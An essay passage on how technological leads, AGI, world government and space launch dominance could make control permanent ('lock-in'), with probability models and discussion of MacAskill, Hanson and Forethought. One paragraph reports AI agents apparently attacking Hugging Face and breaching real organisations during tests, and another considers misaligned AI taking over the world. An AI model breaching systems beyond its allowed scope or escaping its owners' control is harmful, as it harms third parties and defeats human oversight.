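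Some of these causes also limit control over infrastructure. The effect on each limit depends on whether AGI merely exists, one institution dominates the world, or technology has stopped advancing.

| Limit | AGI exists but several powers remain | One institution dominates | Technological maturity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Depends on whose orders the enforcing AI follows | Only rules the institution accepts | Little direct effect |
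| Economic competition | Continues, perhaps faster | Only where the institution allows it | Rivals can catch up but can't invent something better |
| Security rivals | Continue unless the leader gets too far ahead | None on Earth | Depends on whether defence is easier than attack |
| Competing systems | May appear sooner | The institution can adopt or forbid them | No new kinds appear |

AGI could make law either much stronger or useless. A court order works today because police officers and company staff carry it out, often against the wishes of powerful people. If a controller's AI systems do all that work and obey only the controller, the controller can ignore the order. But MacAskill notes that two countries could design their military and police AI to obey a treaty between them and let each other verify this. Such a treaty could bind them far more firmly than the Convention of Constantinople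 bound Britain, which kept enemy ships out of the Suez Canal in both world wars despite the convention's guarantee of free passage.

World dominance by one institution is the most damaging condition, because the institution would by definition have no security rivals and could decide whether the other limits on its control remain. It is also the condition we can learn least about from history. Finnveden and colleagues point out that a world government has only recently become technically possible, so the fact that none has formed yet is little evidence about whether one will.

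At technological maturity, no new invention could destroy a controller's power as shortwave radio destroyed that of the cable companies. But maturity would also end any lead that rests on knowing more than others. ASML is hard to catch partly because it keeps improving its machines. If there were nothing left to improve, a determined follower would eventually catch up. Maturity would therefore favour controllers whose advantage is land, energy or military force over those whose advantage is skill.

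Even in a world with several powers, the division of control could become permanent if territory were much easier to defend than to attack, a condition called defence-dominance. In the past this condition never lasted, because new weapons overcame castles and trenches, but at technological maturity no new weapons would appear. MacAskill thinks that star systems in particular might be so easy to defend that whoever settled them first could hold them indefinitely. Defence-dominance would preserve whatever distribution of control existed, so widely shared control would become as hard to undo as a monopoly.

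### Lock-in escape velocity

Temporary control could become irreversible if the controller can keep extending it. MacAskill imagines the leaders of a world government who can very probably stay in power for ten years. They use those years to make another 20 very likely, and those 20 to make another 40 very likely. He says leaders who can keep this up have reached "lock-in escape velocity". The point of no return could then come well before anyone has the technology for permanent control.

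The argument depends on how quickly the risk falls. If it stays at 5 per cent in every period, all such leaders eventually lose power. If it starts at 5 per cent and halves each period, the chance of never losing power is

$$(1-0.05)(1-0.025)(1-0.0125)\cdots \approx 0.90$$

Most of the danger comes early. The first period accounts for about half of it, and the first four for more than nine-tenths.

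Permanent control requires the risk of losing power in each period to shrink, as well as the periods to lengthen. Suppose the periods double in length, as in MacAskill's example, but the risk in each stays at 5 per cent. The first 17 periods would last 1.3 million years, and 42 per cent of such leaders would survive them. That is easily long enough to count as lock-in for Finnveden and colleagues. But the other 58 per cent would have lost power by then, and the survivors would eventually lose it too.

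The studies of companies, empires and premodern states found no sign of risk falling with age, let alone at this rate. MacAskill therefore needs a new cause of falling risk, and he proposes AGI, longer lives and better surveillance. Each could plausibly reduce some risks, but others might grow in the meantime. For example, surveillance helps leaders find rebels, but it also creates a powerful surveillance service that could turn against the leaders.

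### Would an immortal institution keep its goals?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality leads to stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (2022), he points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change a lot. Software doesn't age biologically either, but it stops working properly over time, and its owners keep changing what it does. Immortality doesn't bring dominance either, since it is easy to imagine a world of competing immortals.

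Finnveden and colleagues can answer the comparison with firms and nations by noting that people run them, and people die, disagree and respond to social pressure. A city also can't restart a perfect copy of its founders to check whether they approve of its plans. The comparison with software is harder to answer. An old program usually fails because the machines and programs around it have changed, even though its own code hasn't. An institution with perfectly preserved goals could fail for the same reason. It could avoid this by preventing the world from changing, but only if it already dominated the world.

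To Hanson, such dominance seems possible only if a single AI quickly becomes far more capable than all of humanity, which he considers unlikely. This objection barely affects the argument of Finnveden and colleagues, who start from an agreement among most of the world's powers and don't claim that such an agreement will happen. It is a stronger objection to MacAskill, who thinks lasting control is reasonably likely this century, partly because he expects AI progress to speed up further AI progress until even a small lead becomes decisive. Hanson adds that control wouldn't last forever, because any ruler of Earth would have to compete with alien civilisations in roughly a billion years. Finnveden and colleagues agree that aliens are the most likely cause of an eventual end, but a billion years of control would still be a lock-in.

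A more immediate doubt is whether AI can reliably serve its owners at all. In August 2026 OpenAI published a technical report on an attack that its agents had probably carried out on the AI company Hugging Face during a test, and Anthropic had disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations in misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency. Finnveden and colleagues accept that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably do what its owners want. They think a dominant institution would find this easier, because it could use slow and costly methods and wouldn't need AI that was much more capable than people. It could also forbid everyone else from using faster but less reliable AI.

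That helps only an institution that already dominates. A leader with rivals close behind doesn't have decades to check its AI. If it hurries and the AI turns out to be unfaithful, the leader may lose control, but the four limits might not return. Finnveden and colleagues think it more likely that misaligned AI systems would rule the world. Users of infrastructure would then have a new controller, perhaps one even harder to remove.

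### Competition, and the powers meant to restrain it

Competition might shape the future instead of any controller. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi calls this an evolutionary future, in which competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. His main example is farming, which spread without anyone deciding that humanity should adopt it. Early farmers were less healthy than hunter-gatherers, but farming fed more people from the same land, so farming groups tended to win conflicts over territory. Hunter-gatherers had to move away, take up farming or die.

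Assadi names three conditions that could stop such a process: a world government, strong coordination among several powers, or a defensive advantage so strong that each power can ignore its competitors. If competition always wins when all three are absent, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least the chance that they are all absent. If each condition has a 60 per cent chance of being absent, given that the earlier ones are absent, this minimum is about 22 per cent. To get it below 1 per cent, each condition would have to be nearly 80 per cent likely even if the earlier ones had failed. Assadi doesn't defend any particular estimate, but argues that dismissing the possibility requires rather confident beliefs.

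This counts against the lock-in of a controller, but not against lock-in in general. Competition could settle into an arrangement that nobody chose or can leave. Assadi also gives a reason to think technological maturity would make competition more powerful. When technology changes quickly, the practices that suit one period go out of date before they can spread everywhere. Once it stops changing, the most competitive practices have unlimited time to replace the others.

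Finnveden and colleagues mention a possible solution, which is that AI systems might compete equally well whatever they ultimately want. An AI that values music could run a mine as efficiently as one that values only expansion. But it would presumably want to use some of its resources for music. If that reduces its growth from 10 to 9 per cent a year, the AI that values only expansion will be two and a half times as large after a century and almost 100 times as large after five centuries. The AI that values music could wait until the competition was over before using resources for music, but that works only if the competition ends.

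One response is to create a central power that holds competition back long enough for people to think about what they want. MacAskill favours something like this in *What We Owe the Future*, but admits the paradox that society may have to lock in some institutions to prevent a worse lock-in. Hanson replies that a body strong enough to do this could also cause the lock-in it was meant to prevent. He expects values to converge much faster under such a body than under open competition, though he calls this a guess.

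His warning applies directly to infrastructure. An international authority that could stop any country from monopolising rocket launch would need the power to ground that country's rockets, and whoever captured the authority could ground everyone's. Finnveden and colleagues suggest institutions that resist all change except through a few processes that people endorse, such as democratic votes. That is a reasonable aim, but building such an institution might require some of the same techniques as locking in specific values. The Baruch Plan failed over a related problem, because the Soviet Union would have had to rely on an international authority before it had any means of resisting that authority.

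### Could a launch lead close off space?

In a Forethought podcast (2026), the researchers Avi Parrack and Tom Davidson discuss how SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once Starship is flying, and whether the country could use that lead to lock rivals out of space permanently.

SpaceX's lead in launch is growing. On 14 November 2026 Starship's upper stage reached orbit, released a batch of Starlink satellites and returned to its launch tower, where mechanical arms caught it. *Starship's triumph and Vulcan's failure* (Dreier, 2026) reports that no fully reusable upper stage had done this before. The next day United Launch Alliance's Vulcan, flying again after a partial failure, did not reach orbit.

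Still, SpaceX's current share is well below 99 per cent. It put more than 2,200 tonnes into orbit in 2025, over 80 per cent of the world total, according to the Washington Examiner's *SpaceX has a monopoly* (2026). Everyone else therefore launched at most about 550 tonnes. If that total stayed the same, SpaceX would need to launch about 54,000 tonnes a year for a 99 per cent share, or roughly 540 Starship flights carrying 100 tonnes each. If the total grew tenfold, SpaceX would need 5,400 flights a year, so its share depends as much on China's progress as on Starship's.

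To stop others from reaching orbit, the United States would need to be able to destroy their rockets as they rise, because a large share of launches wouldn't be enough by itself. The Golden Dome missile defence programme plans to do something close to this with interceptors in orbit. An interceptor that can hit a missile soon after lift-off could in principle hit a satellite launcher too. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) traces the design to Brilliant Pebbles, a project of the 1980s and early 1990s that needed far more launches than was practical at the time. The Pentagon wants thousands of interceptors, but the constellation doesn't exist yet, according to Scientific American's *The Pentagon wants thousands of missile interceptors in orbit*.

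The fleet has to be large because satellites in low orbit move quickly, and at any moment most are too far from a given launch site to reach a rocket fired there. If one in 200 is close enough, a fleet of 2,000 can fire at about ten rockets at once. A country that launched 15 together would get at least five through. The United States would need 3,000 satellites to stop them all, and the extra 1,000 might cost it much more than five extra rockets would cost its rival.

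Forethought's discussion covers several ways rivals could respond, including jamming, hacking, ground-based lasers and strikes on launch sites. None of these requires a launch industry as large as SpaceX's. The United States launches most of its rockets from a few sites in Florida, California and Texas, so a lead that depends on hundreds of flights a year is vulnerable to attacks on those sites. Such attacks would be acts of war, but so would shooting down another country's rockets. Parrack expects the United States to build the capability but refrain from using it. The United States also held back during its nuclear monopoly, though partly because it had few bombs.

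Rivals are also slowly building their own alternatives, as the history of satellite navigation would suggest. China recovered an orbital-class booster for the first time in the summer of 2026, according to CSIS's *Space Launch Capacity and Contenders* (2026), and the Chinese start-up LandSpace recovered one a few weeks later. SpaceX first did so in December 2015, so China was a little over ten years behind on that step. Russia has begun launching its own internet satellites. Analysts at The Washington Post connect this to Russian troops losing Starlink in Ukraine, according to UNIAN's summary of their article. Losing access gave Russia a reason to build a substitute, as has happened in other cases, but its network is still very small.

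The strongest argument that a launch lead could last is that the leader gains further advantages once it is in space. Forethought lists several, including scarce orbital slots, more chances to improve designs, experience with robots in space, and material that doesn't have to be launched from Earth. The material could matter most. Once a country can build factories from lunar or asteroid material, its growth in space no longer depends on rockets, so a rival could match its rockets and still not catch up.

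### Which would come first

Whether a lead becomes permanent depends on whether the leader can escape the limits on its control before they take effect. Those limits have been slow and irregular. The Soviet Union tested an atomic bomb four years after the United States did, and a court ruled against Google 19 years after the company first paid Apple for exclusivity. Users of the Atlantic cables waited about 60 years for shortwave radio. Nobody has seen a leader make its position permanent, so there is no record of how long that takes.

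Suppose that in any year each of these two events has a fixed chance of happening. If the limits take $L$ years on average and permanence takes $P$ years, the chance that permanence comes first is

$$\frac{L}{L+P}$$

With $L = 20$ and $P = 60$, the chance is 25 per cent. If AI made everything ten times faster, both times would shrink tenfold and the chance would still be 25 per cent. If AI sped up only the leader, so that $P$ fell to 6 and $L$ stayed at 20, the chance would rise to 77 per cent.

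Much therefore depends on whether the limits would accelerate too. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) examines whether the leader in AI could gain overwhelming power through economic growth alone. One objection is that technology leaks to other countries. A commenter in the paper's LessWrong discussion replies that leaks and spying happen at human speed. If the leader makes progress at 100 times the normal rate, others won't copy it 100 times as fast. A rival four months behind would then be missing 33 years of progress at the normal rate.

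According to a comment on *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, the economic argument is that if larger economies grow faster, an actor with more than half of the world's resources that doesn't trade will gain an ever larger share. Suppose the leader starts with 60 units of output and grows at 6 per cent a year, while the rest of the world starts with 40 units and grows at 4 per cent. If each growth rate rises in proportion to output, the leader's share reaches 69 per cent after 10 years and 86 per cent after 15. If both economies grew at the same fixed rate, it would stay at 60 per cent. Growth in this model soon becomes infinite, so something would have to slow it down, and the result depends heavily on whether that happens before or after the leader is too far ahead to catch.

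AI would probably speed up some limits on control less than others. Courts and legislatures move only as fast as people can deliberate, and people may want to keep it that way. Competitors with their own AI could move faster if they had enough chips. Military action is already quick, since a missile can reach a launch site in less than an hour. Physical bottlenecks would slow the leader too, because AI can speed up rocket design but can't make a launch pad's concrete set faster. In August 2026 President Trump set a target of more than 1,000 space launches and re-entries a year by 2030. According to UNIAN's summary, American regulators authorised only 205 commercial space operations in the previous financial year, and ageing launch pads are now the tightest constraint.

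The most dangerous case is a leader that gains a large advantage over law and ordinary competitors before its rivals feel threatened enough to use force. Many of the steps would look harmless, because adding another satellite, factory or data centre is a normal commercial decision. A foreign government that attacked one would seem to be the aggressor.

### When the effects outlast the control

A controller's decisions can have lasting effects even after it loses control. In 1494 Spain and Portugal agreed in the Treaty of Tordesillas to divide the lands outside Europe between them. Other European powers ignored the treaty, and neither signatory could enforce it for long. But it assigned the eastern part of what became Brazil to Portugal. Brazil became independent in 1822, and more than 200 million people there now speak Portuguese.

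An allocation of space could last much longer, because there would be no earlier inhabitants and perhaps no practical way to conquer a star system. MacAskill considers several ways to make the first allocation. If groups could keep whatever they reached first, those with the most launch capacity would gain the most. An auction would favour whoever was richest at the time. Suppose one country claims 70 of 100 star systems and later breaks up into ten independent states that often quarrel. Control has dispersed, and a trader in those systems can now choose among ten authorities instead of one. But the states and their descendants still hold 70 systems, and the groups that arrived late still hold 30. They can trade, though the late groups have less to trade with.

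Technical standards can persist if later users build on them. If the first interstellar settlers chose a format for communication between stars, nobody would need to enforce it a thousand years later, because anyone who changed it alone would be unable to talk to the others. A country that set up its own root zone would similarly cut itself off from part of the internet.

This makes the loss of control weaker evidence against lock-in, because people rarely keep power but their choices can still matter after they lose it. Whether anyone can choose such effects on purpose is a separate question. The negotiators at Tordesillas could not have known what language people would speak in São Paulo. MacAskill counts only effects that predictably make the future better or worse. He thinks the American founders may turn out to have achieved one, if the United States reaches superintelligence first and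 builds its constitutional values into the institutions that follow. Even then, the result would have depended on a good deal of luck.
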